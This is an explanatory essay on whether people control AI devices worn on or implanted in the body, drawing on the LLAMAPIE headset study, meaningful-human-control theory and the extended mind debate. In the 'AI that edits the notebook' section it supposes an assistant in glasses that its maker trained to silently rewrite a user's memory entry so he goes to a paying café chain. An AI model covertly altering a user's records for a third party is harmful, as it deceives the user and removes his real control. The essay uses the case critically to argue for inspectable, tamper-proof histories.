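# Human control over AI systems worn on or built into the body, compared with external tools

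## What does it mean to control a system that is worn or built into the body?

Body-worn and body-integrated AI systems are worn or implanted devices that use machine learning to interpret signals from the wearer or the surroundings and act on them. They include smart glasses that describe what the wearer sees, earbuds that offer advice during a conversation, prosthetic hands that finish a grasp, electrical muscle stimulators (which pass current through the skin to make a muscle contract) and brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands. Whether people can control these devices as well as they control a phone, a laptop or a hand tool matters to engineers and psychologists, and also to philosophers and lawyers, because it affects who is responsible for what the device does.

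Suppose someone forgets the name of an old project during a job interview. If she uses a chatbot on her phone, she notices the gap, types a question, reads the reply and chooses whether to use it. A proactive assistant in her earbud instead monitors the conversation, estimates that she needs help and plays the name before she asks. Both may give her the same name. With the earbud, she can still choose whether to repeat it, but she does not choose whether to ask, when to ask or what to ask about.

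*LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant worn as a headset with one used on a web page. In the headset system, a small language model follows a live transcript of the conversation and classifies at each pause whether the wearer needs help. If so, a larger model writes one to three words, which the bone-conduction headset plays, or produces nothing if it finds no need. Fifteen people studied an unfamiliar topic for a few minutes and then answered questions about it in conversation. They got 37.0% right unaided, 88.9% with GPT-4o open on a web page, and 86.7% with the headset. After each question, they took an average of 3.29 seconds to begin answering unaided, 13.38 seconds with the web page, and 4.89 seconds with the headset. On a five-point scale of disruption, they rated the web page 4.73 and the headset 2.4.

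Most of the time saved probably came from software that started the exchange on its own, and little of it from playing the sound in the ear. Five of the participants also used GPT-4o's voice mode through the headset, with instructions to reply in one to three words. They had to ask aloud, and they took 11.67 seconds on average, nearly as long as with the web page. Five people is a tiny sample, and the two assistants ran on different models. Still, Chen and colleagues also found that their larger model wrote slightly better advice when a trigger placed at the right moment replaced the small model. They simulated those triggers in synthetic dialogues, without real wearers, but the result suggests that an in-ear assistant could wait for a request and lose little in the quality of its help.

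### What "close to the body" covers

People who call a device "close to the body" usually mean several features at once. Five of these matter for control, and a device can have any one of them without the others.

The most obvious feature of a worn or built-in system is that it sits on the skin or under it. Some devices also sense continuously, which means they take in signals from or around the wearer without waiting for a command. Software can only offer help unprompted if a microphone or camera has been running. Some devices also move the wearer's limbs or change what the wearer sees and hears. A person needs a few tenths of a second to notice something and respond, so nobody can stop an action that finishes sooner. Removing a device can be as simple as undoing a buckle, or it can require surgery.

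| Device | On or in the body | Senses continuously | Acts on muscles or perception | Can finish before the wearer reacts | Hard to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wristwatch | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Phone in the hand | Only while held | Often (location, motion) | Barely | Sometimes, when an app acts by itself | Easy to put down, harder to live without |
| Watch that takes notes on conversations | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
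| In-ear assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes, it adds speech | Not with advice, which the wearer hears before using | No |
| Muscle stimulator on the skin | Yes | Only with added sensors | Yes | Depends on the design | No |
| Implanted brain-computer interface | Yes | Yes, while it runs | Only if it also stimulates | Depends on the design | Yes |

People have worn plain wristwatches against the skin for a century, and these raise no serious question of control. A phone has more of the features than a plain watch does, even though it spends much of the day in a pocket or on a table. The two kinds of watch in the table are both strapped to the wrist, but the newer kind adds sensing. *When devices start listening to the world around us* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes an Apple Watch Series 12 feature that picks out conversations during the day and turns them into short notes. The wearer has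 to enable this feature and can switch it off. Another feature transcribes the previous 15 seconds of speech when the wearer double-clicks the crown, which is possible only if the watch was already processing sound before the click.

A device worn on the body can still be easy to give up. For *AI devices that see, listen and record*, Eadicicco (2026) wore Meta's camera glasses, a listening wristband from Amazon and a clip-on recorder over several months. Eadicicco reports that the devices often ended up in a backpack or a desk drawer because using them around other people felt strange.

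Unprompted action is becoming a design goal in this field, so it is easy to mistake for a property of wearing the device. *EgoVoice* (2026) trains a single model on first-person video and sound to determine whether to speak, when, and what to say. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey, defines proactive interaction as glasses starting or changing help based on context, without a fully specified command. It warns that badly timed prompts can distract the wearer or expose private matters. A laptop with its camera on could also act unprompted, so distance from the body alone is not enough to compare worn systems with external tools. Researchers who find that people control one worse than the other need to identify the feature responsible.

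### Control, agency and ownership

In everyday talk about being in control, people conflate three notions. One is actual control, the degree to which what happens depends on what the person intends and would change if the intention changed. For example, a cyclist who turns the handlebars left goes left, and would have gone right if she had wanted to.

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and directing one's own actions and their effects. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) gives examples of people who have this feeling without having control. A survey of pedestrian crossings in New York found that most of the buttons do nothing because timers run the lights, yet people press them and feel that they have triggered the green signal. In the 1960s, a sociologist watched cab drivers in St. Louis play dice and saw them throw harder when they needed high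 numbers and more gently when they needed low ones. People can also control something without feeling that they do. Someone who sets the heating to come on at six in the morning controls the radiators while asleep.

Moore also separates a feeling of agency, the faint background sense that accompanies voluntary movement, from a judgement of agency, which is what people report when they think about who did what. The two can differ. If something unexpected happens after a person presses a key, it does not feel like her doing, but if she was alone in the room she will conclude that she caused it. The distinction matters for worn AI because questionnaires collect judgements. A wearer who repeats a name from the earbud may sincerely report that she answered the question herself.

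The sense of ownership is the experience that a limb or a device belongs to one's own body. When a doctor taps below a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the patient feels that the leg is their own but not that they made it kick. Some people with schizophrenia experience a much more disturbing separation between ownership and control. Moore quotes a patient who accepted that his own hand was picking up a pen but said of his hand and fingers, "I don't control them."

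A worn device can provide a sense of ownership, a sense of agency and actual control to different degrees. The user of a prosthetic hand might feel that it is part of her body (ownership) and that she closed it (agency), even though software picked the grip. These feelings would not show how much she actually controlled the hand. The only way to find out would be for her to change her intention and see whether the grip changed with it.

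### Tracking and tracing

Dependence on someone's intention is a weak test of control. An outcome may depend on an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, but he has neither the information nor the options to steer it. In 2013, Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36 proposed the term "meaningful human control" for what such an operator lacks, as part of the campaign against autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it that designers could try to satisfy.

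Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The requirement to respond to reasons is not met if a phobia keeps a person indoors when someone outside needs help, even though she knows she ought to go. A person acting under brainwashing fails the requirement of ownership, which is different from ownership of a limb. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then count machines as part of the process through which people act, and cite in support the view that human minds extend into artefacts.

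Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This means that if the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. A system can fail this condition while producing correct answers. One image classifier separated huskies from wolves without error, but it had learned to detect snow, because most wolves in its training photographs stood on snow. It would have reported a husky on snow as a wolf. The same failure could be lethal in a naval defence system that classified an incoming enemy missile as friendly because allies use that type.

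A system can meet the condition without becoming more capable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car that cannot safely handle cyclists and pedestrians may still count as under meaningful control if planners give automated cars separate lanes. The lanes keep the car out of situations where its behaviour would diverge from human reasons.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them accountable for it. The standard example is a drunk driver who causes a crash. He was in no state to control the car at the time, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Tracing fails when the people who understand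 the system are not the ones who accept responsibility for it. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

Neither condition mentions distance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control in the morally relevant sense does not require someone nearby in space or time to operate the system directly. By the same reasoning, contact with the body does not by itself put a device under its wearer's control. The legal article *Merging man and machine* applies the concept to soldiers who operate weapons through brain-computer interfaces. It concludes that people cannot meaningfully control reactive interfaces, which read the brain's response to a stimulus rather than a deliberate command, and that weapons operated this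 way are therefore unlawful. This conclusion rests on legal argument rather than measurements, but it concerns a device about as close to its user as a device can get.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account leaves open whose reasons a system should track. For a car, they put the traffic rules ahead of one driver's own interpretation of them. For a device in the ear or on the arm, the wearer is the obvious candidate, though the manufacturer, an employer or a doctor may have set it up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails the tracing condition to manipulation or subliminal persuasion, in which a person's behaviour responds to someone else's reasons.

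Even once the right person is identified, that person has more than one layer of reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track near-term reasons perfectly while failing to track longer-term ones. An earbud that supplies every name its wearer forgets gives her what she wants at that moment. But if she also wants to stop forgetting names, or to let the interviewer see what she actually knows, the same help works against her.

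### Is the standard too vague to use?

Diplomats and philosophers have complained about the word "meaningful". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls it the weak point of the weapons debate, too vague and contentious to negotiate over. Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, observes that the works that demand meaningful control most insistently often do not specify what it would look like in practice. Of those that do, some require a human to control every attack directly, which makes the standard a "ban in disguise" that would rule out anti-missile defences in service for decades.

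Wood also objects to the tracking condition itself. He sets his office thermostat to 72°F. A colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is coming to a meeting, which gives him a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot detect that reason. Wood then upgrades the device to sense his own temperature and learn to keep the room feeling like 72°F to him. On the day of the visit he forgets about his colleague and wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Wood says the thermostat is still very much under his control, even though it has failed to track a relevant moral reason.

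A defender could reply that the 2018 account already allows for this. On that account, the relevant reasons depend on context and a system under meaningful control may still serve bad ends, so a thermostat that tracks its owner's reasons about his own comfort could qualify. But the verdict then depends on a prior choice of which reasons count, which shifts part of the vagueness from "control" to "relevant". That seems tolerable for a thermostat, whose owner can foresee everything it will do, but less so for an assistant that composes new advice all day.

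Defenders can also point to work that makes the standard more precise. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, resolves an ambiguity in the account so that designers can apply it. Another group has derived four properties from tracking and tracing that engineers can aim for. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) applies the idea to driving. It compares steering that driver and automation share through forces on the wheel with steering that passes back and forth between them, using both measures of behaviour and drivers' own reports. Using both is sensible given the New York buttons. *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (2024), a thesis from Radboud University, argues that research on the sense of agency can give the philosophical standard an empirical footing. Such research may show that reasons and intentions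 matter to how people experience control, but it cannot replace checking what the system responds to. Wood himself grants that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supply solid philosophical grounding and that the concept is worth keeping. On balance, the objection is right about the slogan but much weaker against tracking and tracing, which are definite enough that a classifier can fail them even if all its answers were correct.

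Wood's own proposal is useful for worn systems, although he wrote it about weapons. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, where a person decides on an outcome, sets limits in advance and lets the machine carry it out, from "will-offloading" systems, where people defer to the machine's recommendations. He attributes much of the danger to the machine giving its recommendation first, which frames all the thinking that follows. Design and training can reduce this effect, and he does not claim that all decision aids have it. If he is right, ranking systems by physical intrusion could mislead. A muscle stimulator that moves a finger on a schedule the wearer chose might extend her will, while an earbud that only offers suggestions might erode it.

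### Four tests

These arguments yield a working list of questions to ask of any worn or implanted system, and of any external tool set against it.

1. Does the system respond to the wearer's reasons? This is tracking, with the wearer as the person who counts. Eadicicco's wristband gives one example of each outcome from a single evening. It overheard her mention an autumn move and reminded her to book movers, which helped. It also inferred that the move was making her anxious and suggested she photograph a beloved corner of her home, when she felt no such anxiety. Amazon says that such insights can be less precise early on, when the device has little context.

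2. Can the wearer tell what it is doing? Tracing requires someone to understand the system, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make the check feasible. The wearer of an in-ear assistant hears every word it plays. She has no way to hear what the software considered and held back.

3. Can the wearer veto an action in time? A veto stops an action before it takes effect, so a stop button that works a second late does not count. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems to which pilots defer by default in split-second emergencies, but the pilot can override them. Advice in the ear is easy to veto in one way, since the wearer can decline to repeat it, and impossible in another, since she cannot unhear it.

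4. Can the wearer later change the system or give it up? A person can hardly treat a process as her own, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, if she has no say in whether it continues. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, asks for assistants whose initiative the wearer can adjust over time, with detailed guidance while learning a task, occasional reminders later and the option to suspend help altogether. It adds that software should not read one dismissed suggestion as a permanent preference.

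The list is narrower than the 2018 account because its tests are only about the wearer. They focus on her because it is her body and her conversation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also accept a designer or a legislator as the human whose reasons a system tracks. That is sometimes right, as with a safety limit on stimulation current that no wearer should be able to raise.

*Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* proposes studying whether people can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while they continue what they were doing, and argues that this would reveal more than how often they accept suggestions. The survey also notes that Satori, a prototype assistant, can give mismatched guidance when the wearer acts outside the camera's view. Asking the wearer to confirm each step would catch some of those errors and improve the wearer's veto, but frequent confirmation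 can interrupt the task and sacrifice some of the speed that made the device worth wearing.

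## Can a worn AI system be part of the wearer's mind, and would that give the wearer control of it?

If a worn AI system were part of the wearer's mind, the question of whether she controls it might seem not to arise, because there would be no separate device for her to control. People rarely ask whether someone controls her own memory, as they might ask about her car. Some philosophers hold that objects outside the brain can literally be parts of a person's mind. The best-known defence of this view, called the extended mind thesis, is *The Extended Mind* by Clark and Chalmers (1998). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used this view in their account of meaningful human control.

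Some worn devices may well be part of the wearer's mind, but that would not mean the wearer controls them. One of the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for being part of a mind makes a loss of control harder to notice.

### From a Tetris button to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with three people who must judge whether a shape on a screen would fit a slot. The first rotates the shape in her head. The second can press a button that rotates it on the screen. The third, in a science-fiction future, has a neural implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers expect readers to count the implant's work as thinking, like ordinary mental rotation. But the button does the same job as the implant and differs mainly in where it is. They argue that nobody can appeal to the skin or skull to justify treating the button differently, because whether that boundary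 matters is the question in dispute.

The button case describes what real players of the computer game Tetris do. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio studied them and calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Turning it in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players often pressed the button to find out whether a shape would fit, as well as to position it.

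Philosophers call the general rule behind these cases the parity principle. Under it, anything that does a job people would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head is part of the thinking, wherever it is. This is awkward for worn and implanted devices, because an implant in the skull is then no more a part of the mind than a phone in a pocket that does the same job.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and also walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it too before he opened the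 notebook, because the entry plays the same role in guiding his actions as Inga's memory plays in guiding hers. If he had mistakenly written 51st Street, he would have walked there instead, even if his brain were identical.

A sceptic could say Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to the explanation of almost everything Otto does. It would be like saying that Inga went to 53rd Street because she believed her memory held the address.

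They do not claim that any handy source of information is part of its user's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because of how he uses it:

- **Constant availability.** The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when its contents would be relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** When he retrieves an entry, he accepts it without further thought.
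- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether a belief must have been endorsed in the past, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with her memory. They also don't require information to be available at all times, because Inga cannot use her memory while she sleeps, just as Otto cannot use his notebook in the shower or read it in the dark.

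### How well worn AI fits the conditions

A worn system can be more readily available than Otto's notebook and easier to access. Otto has to pick up the notebook, find some light and turn to the right page, while glasses or an earbud are already in place and software can search years of entries in a moment. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* (2021) applies Otto's case to HoloLens, a headset that adds computer images to the wearer's view. *High-dimensional Metaverse Platforms and the Virtually Extended Self* (2024) suggests that wearable sensors and adaptive algorithms may extend emotional and social processes as well as thought.

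In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), Clowes, Smart and Heersmink imagine Otto with software that anticipates what he needs to know. Whenever he wanted to visit the museum, the address would appear before him without his asking, much as it comes to Inga's mind. This is closer to ordinary remembering than leafing through a notebook is.

But constant availability depends partly on the wearer's habits. Eadicicco's recording devices often ended up in a drawer, so they would not have qualified, however well they worked when she wore them. An earbud that speaks only when its software predicts a need also falls short on access, because the wearer cannot call up the information at will. It may be missing when she wants it, and she would not know that the software had it.

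Past endorsement is the hardest condition for generative AI to meet. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, whereas a language model that composes an answer during a conversation produces something the wearer has never considered, let alone accepted. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether someone believes the contents of a page before reading it, and text that doesn't exist until it is needed seems an even weaker candidate for belief. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coined the term "midtended" for cognition that lies between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend her thinking outwards. On this evidence, it is fairly reasonable to count glasses that replay the wearer's own notes as part of her memory, but there is little reason to count an earbud that supplies opinions.

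### Is a close connection enough?

The best-known objection, made by Adams and Aizawa in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, is that Clark looks at how an object interacts with a thinker and ignores what goes on inside the object. They ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" and have Clark answer that the pencil had a mathematician attached. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs adjust to each other at every step, but they do not become one person. Similarly, a notebook may have a large and continuous influence on Otto's thinking without being part of it. Philosophers use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that an object is part of someone's thinking because it influences that thinking.

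In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa add that advocates of the extended mind neglect the "mark of the cognitive", the feature that distinguishes thinking from other processes.

A defender can answer that the pencil doesn't have to think to be part of a mind, just as a single neuron doesn't. Clark and Chalmers rest their case on the role that the entries play in Otto's life, and the close connection matters because it makes that role possible. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher also deny that the main argument for the thesis commits the fallacy. But they think the objection raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a closely connected system and when it stays in one part. They answer that it spreads only if the whole system takes responsibility for what its activity means. Otto and his notebook might meet this condition, since Otto stands by his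 entries. It is much harder to see how a wearer and a chatbot could jointly stand by a sentence that neither had considered a second earlier.

Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) reports that Adams and Aizawa accept that minds could in principle extend beyond the head, and deny only that they actually do. Their conclusion could therefore change if someone built a device that worked enough like human memory.

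Another challenge applies directly to devices attached to the body. In *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (2024), a collection edited by Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich, Mary Walker and Robert Sparrow argue that if a notebook becomes part of the mind by playing the right role, a machine should become part of the body in the same way. A ventilator or a wheelchair would then be part of its user's body if it met similar criteria. Walker and Sparrow say that supporters of the extended mind must either accept extended bodies, with all the practical and ethical consequences, or explain why the argument works only for minds.

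Counting a device as part of the wearer's mind does not settle who controls it. The main rival to the extended mind view is the "embedded" view, which holds that Otto's notebook influences his thinking from outside. The two views differ on where his mind ends but predict the same behaviour. If someone changes the address in the notebook, Otto goes to the wrong street on either view. Control depends on what would happen if his intentions changed, and moving the boundary of his mind does not affect that.

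### Is the wearer with her device a single agent?

One can accept that thinking extends into devices and still deny that the agent does. On this view, an autonomous agent has to experience herself as the source of her actions and understand what her own beliefs and intentions are about. That requires consciousness, and Chalmers himself argued in 2019 that consciousness does not extend, because it needs information that is directly available for controlling the whole system. An entry in Otto's notebook is not directly available, since it has to pass through his eyes and visual cortex before he can use it. The notebook may therefore be part of his memory without being part of him as an agent.

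Suppose, for example, that a user is driving a wheelchair through a brain-computer interface and intends to turn left, but an error causes the chair's software to take over the steering. By luck, the software also turns left. The chair has gone where the user wanted, but she did not steer it. If observers treated the user and the chair as a single agent, they would have no reason to see anything wrong.

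The philosophers Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza defend extended agency on moral grounds. They argue that if a deeply integrated device is part of the agent, it is no longer an outside threat to her autonomy. They also argue that the device gives her more abilities, and that it would be unfair to blame her for failing at a task after losing a device she had always used for it. The point about blame is persuasive. But Farina and Lavazza also require the person to take up the device consciously before it can become part of her, so she must already be able to decide on her own.

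In 1998, Clark and Chalmers recommended seeing "agents themselves as spread into the world". Clark was later more cautious. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him as holding that the organism, and within it the brain, remains the core of an extended system and "currently the most active element". Otto's notebook does nothing until he opens it, but a worn AI assistant that monitors, selects and composes all day could become a more active element than the wearer.

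### An AI that edits the notebook

Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe the new information if someone tampered with his notebook, but they leave the question open. Clowes and colleagues pursue it with a case in which an intruder changes the museum's address in the notebook from 53rd Street to 43rd Street while Otto sleeps. When Otto later goes to visit the museum, he walks to 43rd Street. If the notebook is part of his mind, the intruder has changed one of his beliefs without touching his head.

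Now suppose Otto replaces the notebook with an AI assistant in his glasses. He dictates what he wants to remember, and the software tidies the entries and displays them when they seem relevant. One entry records that his favourite café is the one opposite the museum. The company behind the assistant earns a commission from a chain of cafés and has trained the software to favour its partners. The software rewrites the entry to name the chain's nearest branch. Later, when Otto wants to go to his favourite café, he reads the entry in his glasses and sets off for the wrong café.

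The assistant is as available as before, Otto can reach its contents as easily, and he accepts what it displays as automatically as he once accepted his own handwriting. The new entry does not meet the condition of past endorsement, because he never approved it. Someone who requires that condition could therefore say that the entry is not one of his beliefs. But Clark and Chalmers consider the condition arguable, and Otto ends up in the wrong café whether or not the entry counts as his belief.

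He will probably feel in control throughout, because he wanted a coffee, chose where to have it and walked there himself. But he actually controls little beyond the walking, since the software would have sent him to the same branch of the chain even if he had preferred a different café near the museum.

To discover the change, Otto would have to doubt the entry and compare it with something else. He can't rely on his own memory, which is why he uses the assistant. If he routinely checked every entry, he would no longer endorse them automatically, and the assistant would no longer meet one of the conditions for being part of his mind.

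Otto could partly resolve this conflict by accepting entries without question during the week and going through them with a friend on Sundays. Robert Clowes proposed in 2015 that a device should count as part of someone's mind only if that person can, at least minimally, inspect, police and revise it. A paper notebook makes this fairly easy, since a crossed-out address leaves a mark. Software can overwrite an entry without leaving a trace, so Otto would need a history of changes that the software cannot alter. Designers can provide one, but they would have to do so deliberately, because software does not gain such a history by being part of Otto's mind.

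A ban on all unapproved changes would go too far. Clowes and colleagues describe a fan whose augmented-reality display supplies facts about women's basketball. The maker finds a bug that produces wrong answers and fixes it, which changes what the fan believes. She would probably want the fix, and might reasonably complain if the maker left the error in place. To ask her permission first, the maker would also need to know who she is and how to reach her, which would reduce her privacy. The changes in the Otto's café and basketball examples are both silent, but only the basketball correction serves the user's own reasons, as the tracking condition requires when applied to the contents of a memory.

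A device can also fail that condition without any commission or intruder. In another of their examples, a woman who has decided to diet wears an assistant that predicts her wishes from her past behaviour. It shows her takeaway offers and pictures of a chicken dish she has given up, and then a pizza arrives. The software may adjust in time, but until then it acts on what she wanted before the diet, and each time she gives in, she gives it more evidence that its prediction was right.

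Clowes and colleagues do not conclude that such devices always weaken agency. Millions of people use fitness trackers to set goals and change their own habits, and this kind of planning and self-regulation is central to human agency. But a tracker can be easy to use and very hard to understand. As people rely on these systems for more decisions, the makers' aims become harder to see.

### The comparison with biological memory

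Supporters of the extended mind have a good reply to the altered notebook, which is that people do not directly control much of their biological memory either. They do not choose which names to forget, and they cannot always recall something when they want to. Clark and Chalmers point out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, or that she could drink too much, and that neither possibility is a reason to deny that she has beliefs. It would therefore be unfair to hold Otto's glasses to a standard that Inga's brain cannot meet.

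This argument successfully defends the claim that the glasses are part of Otto's mind, but not the claim that he controls them. If large parts of the mind operate outside a person's control, being part of the mind cannot guarantee control.

The two kinds of memory also go wrong in different ways. Inga may misremember where she likes to drink coffee, but her errors do not regularly favour a company that pays for them. The difference is one of degree, because other people can influence her memory through suggestion or repetition. But they have to go through her senses, often in conversation, where she may notice and object. A company with access to Otto's entries can change them while he sleeps, and can change every other customer's entries the same night.

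Calling the device part of the mind does give Otto a stronger moral claim against interference. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Some philosophers have since argued that destroying a deeply integrated smartphone could count as a kind of assault. The intuition is easier to share in the case of Neil Harbisson, who sees only in monochrome. A device implanted in the bone at the back of his head turns colours into sound, and he regards it as part of his body.

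Such a claim gives other people a duty, but Otto still depends on them to honour it. Honouring it is also difficult because, as Clowes and colleagues note, a company that wanted to leave extended minds alone would have to know which of its customers' files were part of one. It could learn this only by watching how each customer used the files.

### Hostile scaffolding and shared ownership

In his introduction to *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, Heinrichs observes that much of the early work relied on benign tools such as notebooks and hearing aids. These examples may have shaped the whole debate. Writers usually pictured an independent person choosing a tool to serve purposes she already had. More recent writers point out that people do not choose many of the things that support their thinking, and that some of these supports harm them. Timms and Spurrett (2023) call this "hostile scaffolding". A scaffold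 is anything in a person's surroundings that her thinking relies on, and it is hostile when it works against her. Otto's rewritten entry fits this description well because it guides him exactly as a good entry would.

In his own chapter in the collection, Heinrichs argues that deep integration can itself do harm, and that many tools would be better kept peripheral to a person's thinking. Makers of worn assistants commonly try to produce devices that wearers stop noticing, but Heinrichs's argument suggests that some should stay noticeable. For example, Otto would take longer to use an address shown with its source and the date of its last change, but he could use those details to question whether it is right.

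Implants also raise the question of who owns the device. In the same collection, Karina Vold and Xinyuan Liao discuss people who suddenly lost the use of their neuroprosthetics, devices that interact with the nervous system to restore or support a function. Theorists of extended cognition have long required that an extended process belong to the person, which is different from the person merely feeling that it does. These cases suggest that the users never fully owned their devices in the theorists' sense. Vold and Liao still want to count neuroprosthetics as part of the user's cognitive system. They criticize the ownership requirement on several grounds and propose "co-ownership" as a better description of how advanced cognitive technologies work.

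Co-ownership seems more accurate than saying that the implant belongs wholly to the user or wholly to someone else. It also shows how a process can be part of someone's mind without being fully under their control. Another party who shares ownership of the process may be able to change or end it, and the device's physical closeness to the user doesn't prevent this. An implant is harder for its user to remove than Otto's notebook, but it may be no harder for its maker to reach.

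### Mutual regulation in place of control

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from integration. They argue that AI is now so involved in how people direct their attention, reason and decide that researchers should model it as part of the self. Most work on AI safety treats the system as an external agent to be constrained. Gutoreva and colleagues want to replace this with "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI constrain each other, and they would treat safety as a property of the two together. People keep responsibility for goals, values and interpretation in context, while the AI contributes pattern recognition and fast calculation.

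Part of their argument is about timing. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Some researchers have proposed adding a System 0, in which AI filters and arranges information before a person starts thinking about it. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that System 0 still lacks direct empirical support. Otto's café example is still a reason to take the idea seriously, because the rewriting was over before he looked at his glasses, and a button for rejecting suggestions would have come too late.

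Gutoreva and colleagues also draw on the idea of digital twins, models of a particular person that software keeps up to date and uses to simulate her behaviour. They cite Clark's later article on extended minds, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They warn that once such a model becomes part of a personal assistant, it influences the person as well as describing her. In their view, closed-loop systems that detect a brain state and feed it back to the user already have the structure of co-regulation.

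They consider the objection that engineers already know how to keep people in charge of automation, by choosing suitable levels of automation and helping users trust it to the right degree. They answer that these methods assume the supervisor's judgement stays intact, and that a system that changes how its supervisor thinks undermines this assumption. They also consider the objection that people and AI adapt in very different ways, and reply that people coordinate well even with partners who contribute unequally.

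Their practical advice is sensible but more conventional than the theory behind it. Systems should show where information came from, signal uncertainty, make it easy to compare sources and prompt users to verify when the stakes are high. Designers would have to impose all of this on the software from outside. The advice also asks users to treat the AI as a source that could be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as part of themselves. And focusing on the relationship between user and AI leaves out the café chain in Otto's case, which could be paying for the result even if he and his assistant adapted to each other smoothly.

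Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework directly, and that they developed many of its claims with chatbots in mind, so it may not carry over to other kinds of system. They suggest two measures of how closely a person and an AI are joined. The first is mutual information, which expresses how much knowing one series of decisions reduces uncertainty about another. It is symmetric, meaning that I(H;A) = I(A;H) for a person's decisions H and an AI's decisions A. A high value could therefore mean that the assistant follows the wearer closely or that the wearer does whatever the assistant suggests. The second measure, how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, is more relevant to control. But to find out whether the wearer or the AI is in control, an experimenter would have to change the suggestions while the wearer's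 aims stayed the same, and measure how much the wearer's choices changed.

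## Do people feel more in control when the interface is on the body?

In two laboratory experiments that used the same indirect measure, people appeared to feel somewhat more in control when they tapped their own skin than when they pressed a key. Neither experiment involved AI, and the computer only beeped in response to a tap. When software helps to carry out an action, the kind and amount of help also affect how in control people feel, even if they aren't wearing a device. In one experiment, people felt more in control when a computer ignored many of their commands.

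How much these findings say about worn AI depends on what produces the sense of agency, and on whether the indirect measure captures it.

### What produces the feeling

When a person decides to move, her brain sends a command to her muscles. According to the comparator model, which the neuroscientist Chris Frith and his colleagues applied to the sense of agency in the early 2000s, the brain also uses a copy of that command to predict what she will see, hear and feel as a result. It then compares the prediction with the signals that arrive from her senses:

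prediction error = predicted feedback − actual feedback

If the error is close to zero, the result feels like her own doing. As the error grows, the feeling fades.

The model explains why people cannot tickle themselves. The brain predicts the touch and dampens the sensation. Dutta's *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency* (2025) notes that an unexpected delay can make a self-produced touch feel more ticklish and less like one's own action. The model also fits a joystick experiment described in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014). When the cursor's direction differed from the joystick's by more than 50 degrees, participants concluded that someone else was moving the cursor.

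But this comparison cannot be the whole explanation. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) cites a study in which people watched someone else move and felt some agency over the movements if they had first heard instructions describing them. They had sent no command to their own muscles, so their brains had no prediction of this kind to compare with what they saw. Wen and colleagues consider the comparator model useful for explaining control over one's own body but usually insufficient for events outside it.

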